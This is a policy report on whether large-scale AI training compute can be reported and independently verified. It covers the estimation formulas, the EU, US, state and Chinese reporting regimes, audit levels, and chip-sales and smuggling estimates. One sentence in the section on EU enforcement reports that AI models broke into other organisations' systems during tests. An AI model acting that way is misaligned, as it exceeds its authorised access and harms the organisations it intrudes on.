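# Verified reporting of large-scale AI compute: whether it can be built, and what institutions it needs

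## What verified compute reporting means

In verified compute reporting, AI developers, data-centre owners or governments declare how much computing power they hold or use for AI, and an independent party checks their figures. Reporting is no longer new, since the European Union, and for a time the United States, attached duties to AI models trained with more than a set amount of computing power. Checking is much less developed. A regulator would use it to find out whether a company's figures are true. Rival governments would need it more, because neither is likely to restrain its own largest AI projects if it has only the other's word. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI* presents trusted verification as one way to lower the risk of an "AI arms race".

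"Compute" can mean either computing hardware or the amount of calculation the hardware performs. Calculation is measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), each of which is one addition or multiplication of two numbers in the format that computers use for decimals. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, a law-journal article, compares the amount of compute to the distance a car has travelled. In that comparison, FLOP per second (FLOP/s) is the car's speed. The abbreviations look similar, so a total in FLOP can be mistaken for a rate in FLOP/s.

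Today's leading AI models are neural networks, which store what they have learned in a very large set of adjustable numbers called parameters. Training uses enormous amounts of data to adjust the parameters step by step so that the model's predictions improve. Text data is split into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Inference means using the finished model, for instance to answer a question. Developers do both training and inference on AI chips, which are high-end data-centre processors that carry out many operations in parallel. Nvidia's H100 is the usual reference chip. A cluster is a group of chips that works as a single system.

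### Estimating a training run

One way to estimate the compute of a training run starts from the model. For each token, the computer first makes a forward pass through the network, in which each parameter takes part in roughly one multiplication and one addition, so two operations. It then makes a backward pass to work out how to change the parameters. Epoch AI's *Estimating training compute of deep learning models*, a guide from a research organisation that tracks AI models, explains why the backward pass costs about twice as much: each layer of the network needs one calculation for its parameters and another for its inputs, and each of these is about as long as the forward pass. That adds four operations to the first two. With P parameters and D training tokens, the total compute C is

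C ≈ 6 × P × D

Mixture-of-experts models send each token through only part of the network, so for these models P is the number of parameters that a given token uses (the "active" parameters).

The other way starts from the hardware. Multiply the number of chips N by the time L in seconds, by the peak rate H of each chip in FLOP/s, and by the utilisation U, the share of the peak that the chips reach in practice:

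C = N × L × H × U

Utilisation is well below 100% because chips spend time waiting for data from memory and from other chips. Epoch AI's *Estimation*, the method behind its database of models, gives 30 to 50% as typical for large training runs.

A US executive order of 2023, since revoked, set a reporting threshold of 10^26 FLOP. Training a model with 1 trillion active parameters takes 6 × 10^12 operations per token, so a run would reach the threshold after about 17 trillion tokens. The European Commission (2025) uses a peak of 989 trillion FLOP/s for an H100 in its guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models. At 40% utilisation, 100,000 of these chips together perform about 4 × 10^19 operations per second and would reach 10^26 in about 2.5 million seconds, or 29 days.

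Utilisation is the least certain term in the calculation. If an inspector knows that 100,000 H100s ran for those 29 days but has to guess how busy they were, the estimate is 7.5 × 10^25 FLOP at 30% utilisation and 1.25 × 10^26 at 50%, so the guess determines whether the estimate crosses the threshold. The Commission lets providers use any method that they judge accurate to within 30%, provided they document their assumptions. Outsiders' estimates are far less accurate. Epoch AI puts its best-documented estimates within a factor of 3 either way and its speculative ones within a factor of 31. GPT-4 is in the speculative group because Epoch had only second-hand reports about the hardware and the duration. A speculative estimate of 10^26 FLOP covers a range from 3 × 10^24 to 3 × 10^27.

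Having two formulas helps a verifier because they draw on different records. Parameters and tokens appear in the developer's own files. Chips and hours also appear in the logs and invoices of the compute provider, the company that owns the data centre and rents it out. A developer that rents its chips and wants to under-report would have to falsify its own records and hope that the provider's records do not contradict them.

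None of this helps until the parties agree on what to count, and *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* found no agreed standard for measuring training compute. Most published estimates cover only the final run of pre-training, the long first phase in which a model learns from a broad mass of data. The Commission instead counts cumulatively, so if a developer generates 100 samples of private synthetic data and trains on the best 10, the compute for all 100 goes into the total. The Commission leaves out failed experiments and safety evaluations. In distillation, where one model is trained on the outputs of another, usually larger "parent" model, it also leaves out the parent's training. Anthony Aguirre (2025), in the *Appendixes* to *Keep the Future Human*, would count the parent's training. For a small model distilled from a giant one, the two rules could give totals that differ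 many times over, even if everyone reports honestly.

### What developers and states can declare

A declaration can cover chip stocks, data centres, training runs or large-scale deployment. For chip stocks, the owner states how many chips of each type it holds. The recipient can convert these counts into H100-equivalents, so that a chip with twice the computing power of an H100 counts as two. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) discusses an international registry that would hold such figures. A declaration of data centres adds where the chips are and how much computing power each site has. A declaration of training runs gives the compute used to train particular models.

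Sastry and colleagues judged in early 2024 that most AI compute was already going to inference, which means running trained models. Inference is easy to overlook because one chatbot answer takes almost no compute compared with a training run, but a popular model produces an enormous number of answers. Since the same chips can do either job, a party could hide training by declaring its clusters busy with inference, unless a verifier checks the claim.

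Developers will disclose some of these facts more willingly than others. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) points out that full declarations of how a lab uses its compute would contain its core intellectual property, namely its algorithms and model weights (the parameters), while declarations of who owns which data centres are much less useful to a competitor. Ownership declarations are therefore easier to obtain, but they reveal less about what the chips are doing.

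No one proposes to count every computer. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) begins by excluding as much hardware as possible on the ground that it could not support a large training run. This spares owners of personal computers and saves the verifier money. The verifier then has to establish that nobody is using the remaining hardware for a large training run.

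### Correctness and completeness

The terms for judging a declaration come from nuclear inspection. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA, 2013) describes its task under comprehensive safeguards agreements as verifying the "correctness and completeness" of what states declare. A declaration is correct if everything in it is true, and complete if it includes everything the party had to report.

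*Verifying International Agreements on AI* applies the distinction to compute. It calls the party whose compliance is in question the Prover and the party that checks it the Verifier. Correctness means that each declared workload, or computing job, produced its model or output in the way the Prover stated. Completeness means that there was no other large-scale use. The Prover could hide such use on a declared cluster, on an undeclared cluster inside a known data centre, or at a separate site unknown to the Verifier.

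Completeness is harder to verify than the accuracy of the declared figures. Suppose a state declares 100 clusters and gives false figures for five of them. Inspectors who visit 20 at random have a 68% chance of picking at least one of the five, and visiting more sites raises that chance, up to 100% if they visit them all. Now suppose all 100 declarations are true, but the state has left out a 101st cluster. Inspectors could visit every declared site without finding it. They need evidence from outside the declaration, such as a count of all the chips that manufacturers shipped to the country, to compare with the number the state declared.

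The IAEA's safeguards agreements covered all of a state's nuclear material, declared or not, and had for years given the agency the legal right to a complete declaration. But the IAEA acknowledges that the safeguards it had developed by the early 1990s had only a limited ability to check whether a declaration was complete. After the discovery of a clandestine weapons programme in Iraq, the agency had to start developing ways to look for undeclared activities.

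### Three levels of assurance

How much a declaration is worth depends on who vouches for it. The weakest form is the self-report, where the developer states a figure and the recipient must decide whether to believe it. Epoch AI's *Please Report Your Compute* points out that researchers often fail to publish even that. A self-report does let a regulator hold the developer accountable if the figure later turns out to be false, but the UN Scientific Advisory Board is surely right that self-reporting cannot replace external oversight.

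The next level is an audit by a third party with access to private records. Verification in the strict sense is the level above that, and it has to hold up against a state that may be using its own engineers and intelligence services to cheat. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) divides this range more finely, into four AI Assurance Levels (AALs). The scheme covers safety and security audits of whole companies, not just their compute, but it sets out which kinds of audit would find a hidden training run.

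| Level | Auditors' time and access | Undeclared training runs | Readiness, as estimated in January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months; remote access to one system; company statements largely on trust | Missed | Achievable now |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months; samples of training logs, compute allocation records, staff interviews | Missed | Early to mid-2026, with investment |
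| AAL-3, high | Several years; all models, detailed compute accounts, continuous monitoring | Major runs found, if the compute accounts are adequate | Uncertain, possibly early 2027 |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous; tamper-evident logs, evidence from the chips themselves, short-notice inspections | Even relatively small runs found | Uncertain, possibly late 2027 |

Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as the baseline for developers of advanced AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. At both levels, auditors can catch sloppy record-keeping but would miss a run a company chose to conceal. So the audits that will be practical soon can support correctness, at least for the records they sample, but can do little for completeness.

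At AAL-3, auditors still assume that their monitoring equipment works as intended. To avoid relying on that assumption, AAL-4 auditors would use hardware attestation (cryptographically signed statements by a chip about its identity, location or software), take sample chips apart to look for tampering, and offer bounties to whistleblowers who reveal compute missing from the accounts. Brundage and colleagues estimate very roughly that an AAL-1 engagement would cost $300,000 to $600,000 and the top two levels several million dollars a year, which is small beside the cost of a large cluster. They call AAL-4 "treaty-grade" and have agreements between the United States and China in mind. But their auditors start from a known company, and a government could put a cluster in a military facility that belongs to no company. Finding such a cluster would require searching the country.

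Specialists disagree widely about whether anyone can build the top level. The UN Scientific Advisory Board collected estimates for verification between states that relies on mechanisms in the AI hardware. The optimists expected production at scale within two years for tens of millions of dollars, and the pessimists thought it was impossible.

### Why count compute at all

Data, algorithms and skilled people also go into an AI model, so the choice to report compute needs a justification. Sastry and colleagues gave the standard one, and the UN Scientific Advisory Board repeats most of it. It consists of five claims, each of which could turn out to be weaker in practice.

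Compute is necessary, they argue, because developers have bought better models with it. The compute behind notable AI systems doubled about every six months and grew by a factor of 350 million in thirteen years. (Whether it still tracks capability as closely is a separate dispute.)

Large-scale AI compute is detectable because large clusters take up a lot of space and use a lot of power. By Epoch AI's method for estimating power, the 100,000 H100s in the worked example would draw about 138 megawatts, including servers and cooling. Sastry and colleagues cite an estimate that only around 140 data centres of more than 100 megawatts existed in 2023. They also note that an owner could put a data centre underground or inside another industrial plant, that developers might learn to spread training over many smaller sites, and that seeing a building does not tell an observer what its chips are computing.

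Compute is excludable because two users cannot have the same chip at the same moment, and whoever holds the chip can cut a user off. Anyone can easily copy published data and algorithms, so they are not excludable. Excludability matters more for enforcing a rule than for reporting, but a declaration is more meaningful when somebody can act on a false one.

The claim that compute is quantifiable deserves more suspicion than it usually gets. Sastry and colleagues conclude that computing power "can be easily measured, reported, and verified" because chips are countable and have published specifications. It may be easy to measure, although they concede in a footnote that the methods for quantifying training compute are not fully standardised. Verification is harder, because counting chips is easy only for someone whom the owner has let into the building and shown all of them.

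Finally, few companies make the chips. According to the UN Scientific Advisory Board, TSMC manufactures about 90% of the most advanced ones. This may be the most valuable of the five properties for checking completeness, because the sales records of a handful of firms could provide an independent total of chips, which no Prover's declaration can.

Sastry and colleagues also raise objections to their own case. Better algorithms let developers do more with less compute, some dangerous specialised models need little compute, and any control gives people a reason to evade it. The first two would limit the usefulness of even an accurate, trusted compute figure, while only the third makes the figure harder to trust.

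Whether verified reporting is feasible depends on four questions. Can anyone measure compute well enough to base a legal duty on the figure? Can a verifier check the figure without relying on the party that supplied it? Does any institution have the staff, powers and money to check it? And do the parties want the figure checked?

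## What existing reporting laws show

Governments can require AI developers to report on their computing power, and developers have responded. In January 2024 the US Department of Commerce sent a mandatory survey to companies it believed were building the largest models, and received completed responses. The European Commission sent its first formal requests for information under its AI law in August 2026 and was reviewing the replies in October. Neither body is known to have caught a developer reporting a false compute figure or concealing a large training run.

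Some reporting laws use compute only to decide which developers they cover. California's SB 53, for instance, applies to developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations but does not require them to state the number. A developer that wrongly considers itself outside SB 53 has made no statement about its compute that a verifier could check. Other laws do give a verifier something to check, because they require the developer to supply the figure itself or evidence that a model has crossed the threshold.

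| Regime and status | Trigger | What the developer or owner reports, and to whom | Maximum penalty | Check on the compute figure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US order of 2023 and draft rule of 2024; order revoked, rule never final | Training run above 10^26 operations, or cluster above 10^20 operations per second | Current and planned activities, answers to follow-up questions, location and power of clusters; to the Commerce Department | $10,000 fine and a year in prison | Legal power to inspect, but no routine for using it |
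| EU AI Act; duties since August 2025, fines since August 2026 | Model above 10^25 FLOP on the EU market | Notification with supporting information, and compute and energy records on request; to the Commission | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | Commission may demand documents and evaluate models; no known check of a compute figure |
| California SB 53; in force since January 2026 | Model above 10^26 operations, with heavier duties above $500 million revenue | Safety framework and model reports to the public; serious incidents to the state emergency office | $1 million per violation | No figure to check |
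| New York RAISE Act; from January 2027 | Much the same as California | Safety framework to the public; incidents to the state within 72 hours | $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations | No figure to check |
| China's filing rules; in force | Public service that could sway opinion or mobilise people | Type of algorithm and a self-assessment; to the internet regulator | 100,000 yuan for a false filing | No figure to check |

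### The American duty, 2023 to 2025

President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 created two reporting duties. The first required companies developing very capable general-purpose models to report their training activities, who held the model weights, how they protected the weights, and the results of red-teaming (structured attempts to find a system's flaws). Compute served mainly to trigger this duty. The second required anyone who acquired or possessed a large computing cluster to report its location and total computing power.

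The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that also administers export controls on chips, first collected answers through the survey of January 2024. That September it proposed making the survey a regular reporting requirement, and the draft rule in the Federal Register (2024) shows how a government would run one. Every quarter, a company would email BIS to say whether it was carrying out a training run or acquiring a cluster above the thresholds, or planned to within six months. BIS would reply with detailed questions, and the company would have 30 days to answer. The company would have 14 days to fill any gaps in its answers and seven days to respond to a request for clarification.

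A company that had reported once and then had nothing more to report would have to affirm this for each of the next seven quarters. This requirement helps in checking that reports are complete, because a company that hid a training run during that period would be making a false statement as well as an omission, and prosecutors usually find a false statement easier to prove.

The reporting burden was too small to be a serious argument against this rule. BIS thought that between zero and 15 companies were above the thresholds, and it estimated the total burden at 5,000 hours a year. Spread over 15 companies, that is about 330 hours each, or roughly two months of one employee's time.

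The draft is weaker on compute reporting. A company would have had to disclose that a training run exceeded 10^26 operations, but not necessarily by how much. The amount of compute used in a run is not among the four subjects that the draft requires the follow-up questions to cover, although BIS was free to add it.

The cluster threshold was also ambiguous because the draft did not specify a number format. At the H100's usual peak rate, which is for 16-bit numbers, 10^20 operations per second corresponds to about 101,000 chips. An H100 works about twice as fast with 8-bit numbers, so a cluster of about 51,000 chips would have been reportable if counted in 8-bit operations. Owners of identical clusters between these two sizes could have disagreed in good faith about whether they had to report.

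Even on the stricter reading, the duty to report clusters did not cover every cluster that could carry out a reportable training run. A cluster of 50,000 H100s, too small to report, could still reach 10^26 operations in about two months. BIS would then have had only the developer's declaration of the run. For the largest clusters, it could have compared the developer's declaration with the cluster owner's, which would have been a useful check where the two were different companies.

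It is unclear whether anyone would have made the comparison. BIS had the power to investigate, because the draft rested on the Defense Production Act. That act lets the president direct industry for national defence, and it authorises officials to inspect books and premises and to take sworn testimony. But the draft contains no schedule of inspections and no method for testing a figure. Its correction procedure deals with incomplete answers, which an official can spot by reading the response. All the information would also have been confidential, so outside researchers could not have noticed a figure that looked wrong.

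A company that broke the rule would have risked civil and criminal penalties, according to the law firm Hinckley Allen's *Executive Branch Continues to Take Steps to Regulate AI*. The Defense Production Act's own maximum penalty for wilful non-compliance is a $10,000 fine, a year in prison, or both. The fine is negligible for a company that spends billions on chips, but the prison term might deter the executive who signs the report.

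President Trump revoked the order on his first day in office in January 2025, and the Commerce Department never made the rule final, so the United States got only a single round of survey answers. Congress had created the inspection power, but its use for AI depended on a president's order, which the next president could revoke without Congress.

### The European notification duty

The EU's AI Act is harder to undo, since only new legislation can repeal it. It applies to any company that places a general-purpose AI model on the European market, wherever the company is based. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, a model normally counts as general-purpose if its developer used more than 10^23 FLOP to train it and it can generate language, or turn text into images or video. This compute threshold is low: a cluster of 1,000 H100s at 40% utilisation would pass it in three days.

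The law presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP is as capable as the most advanced models and so carries "systemic risk". Its provider must evaluate the model, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. The threshold is a tenth of the American one, and 100,000 H100s would reach it in less than three days.

The provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing 10^25 floating-point operations, or of learning that it will. The notification must include the information needed to show that the model meets the requirement, according to the European Commission's *Article 52* page. The provider may argue that its model is an exception and poses no systemic risk, and the Commission may reject the argument. If the Commission learns of a model that should have been notified but wasn't, it can designate the model as posing systemic risk.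 A scientific panel can also alert the Commission to such models.

The weak point is how the Commission would learn that a developer had failed to notify it. The Commission must publish a list of models with systemic risk, and researchers could compare the list with their own estimates of training compute. But Epoch AI's best-documented estimates are accurate only to within a factor of 3, so a model would need an outside estimate above 3 × 10^25 before researchers could say with much confidence that its developer should have notified the Commission. They would also need to know that the model exists. The Act's duties apply to companies that place a model on the European market, which includes using it internally for processes essential to a service they sell there. A developer that keeps a model for its own research, or a government that trains one for its own use, could stay off the list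 without breaking the law.

Providers must also keep technical documentation and give it to the Commission's AI Office on request. The annex on artificialintelligenceact.eu lists what the documentation must contain, including the compute used for training, the training time and the energy consumption. The AI Office can check the compute figure against the energy figure. Training with 10^25 FLOP on H100s at 40% utilisation takes about 7 million chip-hours, or around 9.7 gigawatt-hours at Epoch's figure for power use. If a provider reported 20 gigawatt-hours for that run, the AI Office would have good reason to ask what the rest was for. However, a provider that does not know its energy consumption may derive it from its compute. The two figures will then agree even if the compute figure is false, so a meter reading from the electricity company would be much better evidence.

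### What the permitted error does to a check

The 30% margin of error that the Commission allows is reasonable for a company that has to make its estimate before training ends, but it makes the 10^25 FLOP threshold less precise. A provider whose best estimate is 8 × 10^24 FLOP has no duty to notify, although the true figure could be as high as 1.04 × 10^25. For any estimate between about 7.7 × 10^24 and 1.4 × 10^25, the true figure could be on either side of the threshold. A regulator who wanted to punish a provider in that range for not notifying would have to show that the estimate was unreasonable, which is harder than showing that it was wrong.

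What providers may leave out is a bigger problem for a verifier than the margin is. Besides failed experiments and the parent models used in distillation, the European Commission excludes auxiliary models, such as the reward models that score another model's answers during training, and "recomputation of activations". To save memory, developers often discard intermediate results from the forward pass and recalculate them when the backward pass needs them. If a developer repeats the entire forward pass, the chips perform eight operations per parameter and token, but only six count under the law.

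An inspector who read the total from the chips could therefore find a third more compute than the provider had declared, even if the declaration was true. To compare the two figures, the inspector would have to subtract the compute used for repeated work, reward models and failed experiments. The provider is best placed to say which jobs those were.

The Commission's worked examples show that an outsider can roughly estimate a model's training compute from public data. For one small language model, the developer had published the training time, 370,000 H100-hours, but apparently not the utilisation. The Commission assumed 50% utilisation and estimated 6.5 × 10^23 FLOP, which is far enough above the 10^23 threshold that any plausible utilisation would have led to the same conclusion.

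*Collection of External Scientific Studies on General-Purpose AI Models*, published by the European Commission's research centre, discusses the need for standardised methods and the difficulty of verifying both declared and undeclared training runs. Commission officials evidently know that a notified figure has not necessarily been verified.

### How the Commission has used its powers

For the first year, the duties applied but the Commission could not enforce them. It still expected companies already training models with systemic risk to notify it by mid-August 2025. According to the law firm WSGR, the AI Office spent that year receiving information from providers and holding technical discussions about compliance.

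On 2 August 2026 the European Commission gained the power to demand information, evaluate models, order corrective measures (including recalling a model from the market) and impose fines. Its *Article 101* page gives the maximum fine as 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, and the grounds include incorrect or misleading answers to a request for information. For a company with a turnover of €20 billion, a false compute figure could bring a fine of up to €600 million. This is a serious deterrent compared with the American penalty, provided the company thinks the false figure might be discovered.

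The Commission used the new powers within weeks. Borak (2026), in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*, reported on 26 August that more than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia had received requests. *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*, a law-firm commentary on Mondaq, describes two sets of requests but dates them to 29 August. One set concerned safety, security, independent evaluations and the monitoring of models after release. The other went to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training data and had not taken part in informal talks with the AI Office. The topics listed for the two sets do not include training compute.

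OpenAI and Anthropic had both disclosed in July that their models had broken into other organisations' systems during tests, and cash.ch's *Brüssel fordert Infos von OpenAI und Anthropic wegen KI-Angriffen* later named the two companies as recipients of requests. A regulator dealing with a recent security incident will understandably ask about security before it asks for FLOP totals. The first real use of the powers therefore provides very little evidence of whether the Commission could verify a compute figure.

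The requests about training data are more instructive because the Act requires providers to publish summaries of that data. The AI Office could therefore find missing summaries by looking for them, without inspectors or access to a data centre. A missing summary was not always a breach, since models on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. Compute notifications go to the Commission privately, so a missing one is much harder to notice. The published list of models could make missing notifications somewhat easier to spot, but it does not have to include the models' FLOP figures.

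The requests have not yet led to any penalties. The Star's *EU questions dozens of companies using new AI powers* (2026) described them as preliminary to a possible formal investigation. On 11 October, Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026) reported that the Commission was still reviewing the replies, some of them from Chinese companies, and noted that a request does not establish a violation. An industry executive quoted in Help Net Security's *How to report an AI Act violation in the EU* (2026) expects corrective orders to outnumber large fines in the first year.

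If a provider's answers are inadequate, the Commission can evaluate the model itself. According to etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026), it is building secure test environments so that it does not have to rely on what providers tell it. These will help it judge a model's capabilities more than its training compute, which is estimated as C ≈ 6 × P × D, where P is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. An evaluator with full access to a finished model can count its parameters, but the number of training tokens is in the developer's records and cannot be determined from the model in the same way.

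Insiders may be the Commission's best chance of catching a false report. The AI Office has an anonymous whistleblower channel for people who work with providers of general-purpose models, including engineers and contractors. An engineer who helped run a hidden training job would know about it even if no instrument recorded it. The public complaints tool is much less useful because it requires complainants to identify themselves and does not accept complaints about providers' documentation duties for general-purpose models. Companies that build products on another company's model have a separate route to the Commission, but they rarely know how that company trained it.

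Companies have cooperated unevenly. In *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*, Soares (2026) reports that Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI signed the voluntary code of practice, a recognised way for providers to show that they comply. X signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta did not sign. Companies that do not sign have the same legal duties, and the Commission has warned that they may receive more requests for information. This is sensible, but it gives a company that plans to conceal something a reason to sign, because the Commission will look less closely at signatories.

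### Laws in which compute only decides who is covered

California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, covers developers that have trained or begun to train a model with more than 10^26 operations. The total includes operations used for later fine-tuning and other substantial changes. Developers must publish a report when they release such a model and must tell the state's Office of Emergency Services about critical safety incidents. Those with more than $500 million in annual revenue must also publish a framework explaining how they manage catastrophic risks, and the state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation.

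Each developer decides for itself whether it has passed 10^26 operations. Revenue, the other criterion, is easier to check because auditors already examine it. If the attorney general suspected that a company with enough revenue was wrongly treating itself as exempt, he would have to estimate its compute with no earlier declaration to start from. This hardly matters at present, because the largest developers are well known and could not plausibly deny being covered, but it would matter more for a company that nobody was monitoring.

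As amended, New York's RAISE Act closely follows California's SB 53, but has a shorter deadline for reporting incidents and an oversight office in the state's Department of Financial Services. It also penalises false statements. Like SB 53, it gives the state information about safety practices but not about how much compute anyone has used.

Illinois's SB 315 is the most interesting of the state measures for verification because, from 2028, it provides for audits by someone other than the developer. Neither California nor New York requires this. How much the audits help will depend on what the auditors can access. On the scale that Brundage and colleagues proposed, auditors who sample company records for a few months would still miss a training run the company chose to conceal. An auditor who only checks whether a company follows its own safety framework may never examine its records of compute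 use.

Under Chinese rules from 2022 and 2023, companies that offer the public an AI service capable of influencing opinion or mobilising people must assess its security and file details of the algorithm with the Cyberspace Administration of China. The filing describes the service, the type of algorithm and the company's assessment of it. The duty to file doesn't depend on how much compute a company uses, and the filing doesn't include that amount. If a company uses false materials to obtain its filing, the regulator can cancel the filing and, in serious cases, fine the company up to 100,000 yuan (about $14,000).

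China's system shows that a large state can make AI companies register before or soon after launching a public service, and can keep doing so for years. It is much less useful for an agreement with the United States, because the filings exist to control the content that AI services give Chinese users. Training runs that never lead to a public service are not covered, and those are the runs a foreign government would worry about.

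### The federal position in late 2026

The US government returned to the subject with Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed on 2 June 2026 and the Federal Register published as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). It directs agencies to develop classified tests of how well AI models can carry out cyber operations. The director of the National Security Agency then decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". The order contains no compute threshold and no duty to report compute. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) explains that the order treats AI as both a strategic asset and a new means of attack, which accounts for its focus on cyber capability.

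Testing what a model can do is a more direct way to find dangerous models than counting operations, but it happens later. Under the draft rule of 2024, the government would have learned of a training run up to six months before it began. Under the 2026 order, a developer may give the government access to a finished or nearly finished model for up to 30 days before it goes to other trusted partners. Developers can decline to take part. The order states that it authorises no mandatory licensing or pre-approval of models. It does not rule out mandatory reporting, so a later rule requiring developers to report compute would not contradict it.

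In September 2026 the president and six technology companies signed a White House accord, which the Associated Press described as covering internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. The accord is voluntary and nobody can enforce it in court. An external auditor could in principle examine a company's compute accounts, but only if the company agreed.

In September 2025, Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal proposed binding federal rules in the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act. The bill would require developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations to take part in a Department of Energy testing programme, with fines of at least $1 million a day for those that deploy a model without doing so. Here, too, coverage depends mainly on compute. An executive order of December 2025 directed the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws and asked the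 Federal Communications Commission to consider a federal reporting standard that would override conflicting state laws. If such a standard were adopted, its content would determine whether anyone in the United States had to report compute.

The proposal most useful to a verifier may be one that would require data centres above 50 megawatts to report their environmental impacts, though it is unrelated to AI safety. At the power per H100 used earlier, 50 megawatts would supply about 36,000 chips, roughly a third of the number implied by the 2023 order's cluster threshold. If the reports included electricity use, a regulator could compare them with a developer's claims about how many chips it was running and for how long. The reports would not show what the chips were computing, and the regulator would still depend on the data centre's owner for the information.

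## What can be observed about chips and data centres

To check a developer's figure without relying on the developer's files, a regulator can look at the chips, the buildings that house them and the electricity they draw. Outsiders have become fairly good at estimating how many AI chips exist, but they are much worse at locating them.

### How many AI chips exist

Nvidia, Google, Amazon, AMD and Huawei design most of the world's AI chips, but few designers own a factory. A foundry, usually TSMC, makes the processor from the designer's plans. A packaging company, or the foundry itself, joins the processor to memory from a supplier such as SK Hynix. Server makers such as Supermicro and Dell build many of the finished chips into servers, which they sell to cloud companies and AI developers.

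Each handover produces an invoice, so these companies could together produce an almost exact count, but they do not publish one. According to Epoch AI, the makers do not disclose exact sales for most chip types and periods, so it estimates sales from revenue. For example, if a company earns $30 billion from a chip that sells for about $30,000, it has sold about a million of them. If the average price was actually $25,000, it has sold 1.2 million.

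For most of the 90% confidence intervals in the resulting database, Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales*, the upper bound is about twice the lower, and each is within a factor of about 1.5 of the central figure. The Nvidia estimates are the most reliable because Nvidia has disclosed some shipment totals that support them. Epoch is least confident in its Amazon estimates, although Amazon's large data centres put a lower bound on the number of chips.

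Epoch AI estimates that makers had sold chips equivalent to roughly 20 million H100s by the end of 2025. About 16 million H100-equivalents were running by then, if a chip takes three months to go from sale to operation. Business Today's *Hidden AI cost* gives the Stanford AI Index's figure as 17.1 million in early 2026. This figure is probably not independent of Epoch's, because the Index and Epoch report the same growth rate, 3.3 times a year. *The impending, inescapable deluge of artificial intelligence* (Satariano, Mozur and colleagues) cites Epoch for about 20 million AI chips in data centres in 2026, but it appears to count physical chips, and one of the newest chips is equivalent to several H100s.

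According to *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026), a Russian report on Epoch's data, the total peak computing power of all AI chips sold rose 2.6-fold between the second quarter of 2025 and the second quarter of 2026. If growth was steady, a stock of 20 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025 would have grown to about 32 million by mid-2026.

H100-equivalents compare chips by their peak speed with 8-bit numbers, but how well a chip runs AI agents on long tasks also depends on its memory and its links to other chips. In the same data, the number of such tasks that the world's chips could handle at once rose 4.6-fold over the same year. A declaration in H100-equivalents is therefore a better guide to how much a state could train than to how much it could deploy.

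Epoch's total still includes chips that have broken down or gone out of service. This makes little difference while the total is growing fast, since most chips are new. Accounting for lost chips would matter more to an inspector, because a state could hide 50,000 chips by declaring that it had scrapped them. The inspector would have to ask for proof that the chips were destroyed.

A regulator with legal powers could replace the estimate with a count by requiring chipmakers to report serial numbers and every later owner to record a resale. This is roughly the registry that Sastry and colleagues discussed. US export law already requires foundries and packaging companies to do part of this work. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) set out extra checks for them. They must presume that an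 advanced processor from a designer without approved status is a restricted data-centre chip unless someone can show otherwise, as Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains. A registry would need the same presumption so that it still counts chips nobody vouches for. Unless China agreed to contribute, the registry would miss chips from China's own foundries, whose output is growing.

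Customs records show roughly where the chips went. Using these records and estimates of domestic production, Epoch AI's *AI chips* page reports that 72% of the AI compute added since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China. But customs codes cannot separate AI chips from ordinary processors and personal computers, according to World Trade Atlas.

### Chips that disappeared after sale

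American export controls have been an unintended test of how well chips are tracked after they are sold. The United States restricted exports of advanced chips to China in October 2022 and tightened the rules a year later. Smugglers responded by buying chips in other countries and sending them to China. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that 660,000 H100-equivalents had reached China illegally by the end of 2025, with a 90% interval from 290,000 to 1.6 million. The central estimate is about 3% of the world stock and roughly a third of all the compute in China.

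Epoch blended two estimates of chip smuggling. For the first, it listed the cases in indictments and press investigations, which came to almost 300,000 H100-equivalents. It reduced this figure to allow for false or exaggerated allegations, then scaled it up to allow for unnoticed smuggling. The scaling matters most, because each chip on the list stands for 1.25 chips if investigators notice 80% of diverted chips, and for ten if they notice 10%. Epoch's central guess is 25%, partly because investigators detect tax evasion and corporate fraud at about that rate. The analogy is sensible, but it isn't evidence of how often they notice diverted chips.

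The second estimate starts from the grey market inside China, where selling restricted chips is legal. Epoch multiplied the number of sellers in 2024, between 38 and 150, by the number of chips each sold a year, which could be anywhere from about 200 to 12,000. It then added an allowance for buyers who arrange their own smuggling. The first method gives a median of about 530,000 H100-equivalents and the second about 700,000. Their agreement is only weak confirmation, because both ranges are wide enough to overlap with almost any reasonable guess and some of the same chips probably appear in both sets of evidence. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank whose method Epoch partly borrowed, had estimated 140,000 smuggled chips for 2024 alone, with a range from 20,000 to 800,000.

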